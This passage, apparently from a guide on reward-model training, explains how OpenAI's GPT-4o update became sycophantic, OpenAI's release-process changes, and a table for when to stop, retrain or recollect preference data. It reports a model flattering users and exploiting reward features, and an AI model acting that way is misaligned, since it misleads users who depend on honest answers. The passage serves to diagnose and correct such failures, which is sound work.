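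The user trial was a weak check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a policy trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. More users would have made that result more precise but no more relevant. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's initial explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

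OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

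The account was published at most a week after the rollback began, so it has no evidence of how well these commitments worked. For other teams, the most useful change is that a tester's impression can now stop a release. An unexplained concern should at least lead to a targeted test. In this case, a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong or about to do something rash would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

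### Stopping, retraining or collecting new data

When independent evaluation shows a decline, the team needs to know whether the reward model can still rank the policy's current responses accurately. At $4 per label, having people compare 400 pairs of these responses costs $1,600. The team can then count how often the reward model disagrees with them and read those cases, which is usually as important as the count.

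| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint is good enough | Stop, and use that checkpoint |
| The reward model agrees with people, but they see little difference between responses | Stop, because little improvement is left |
| The reward model overrates one feature that the team can name | Retrain it with pairs that reject the feature |
| The reward model is close to guessing, with no single cause | Collect new pairs from the current policy |
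| People prefer the responses, but experts think they do harm | Change the question or the reward signal |
| The policy was never better than the SFT model | Test the reward model and training code again |

Stopping takes the least time and is often the right choice when a release is close. The team can release the earlier checkpoint while it works on a better reward model.

Retraining on existing data works when the data already shows which replies are better. If the policy has started writing four paragraphs of sympathy, the team can pair those replies with shorter ones that include a practice plan, and have people confirm which are better. A few hundred pairs may be enough to correct one habit, but the team should then check that the policy hasn't developed another. Making more passes over the old pairs is unlikely to help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model for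 four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Collecting new preference data is the slowest option and can take weeks. It is worthwhile when the reward model's errors have no common cause, or when the policy now produces kinds of responses that nobody has compared before. The new pairs should come from several checkpoints, including the one where quality peaked, so that the reward model learns to distinguish good behaviour from an exaggerated version of it. Policy training can then resume from the peak checkpoint.

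The fifth row of the table covers the GPT-4o case, where more labels of the same kind would make the problem worse. If annotators reward agreement because the question asks which reply they like, a reward model trained on more of their labels will more reliably give agreement high scores. The team has to ask a different question, such as which reply would leave the person better off tomorrow, and have people with relevant expertise answer it.
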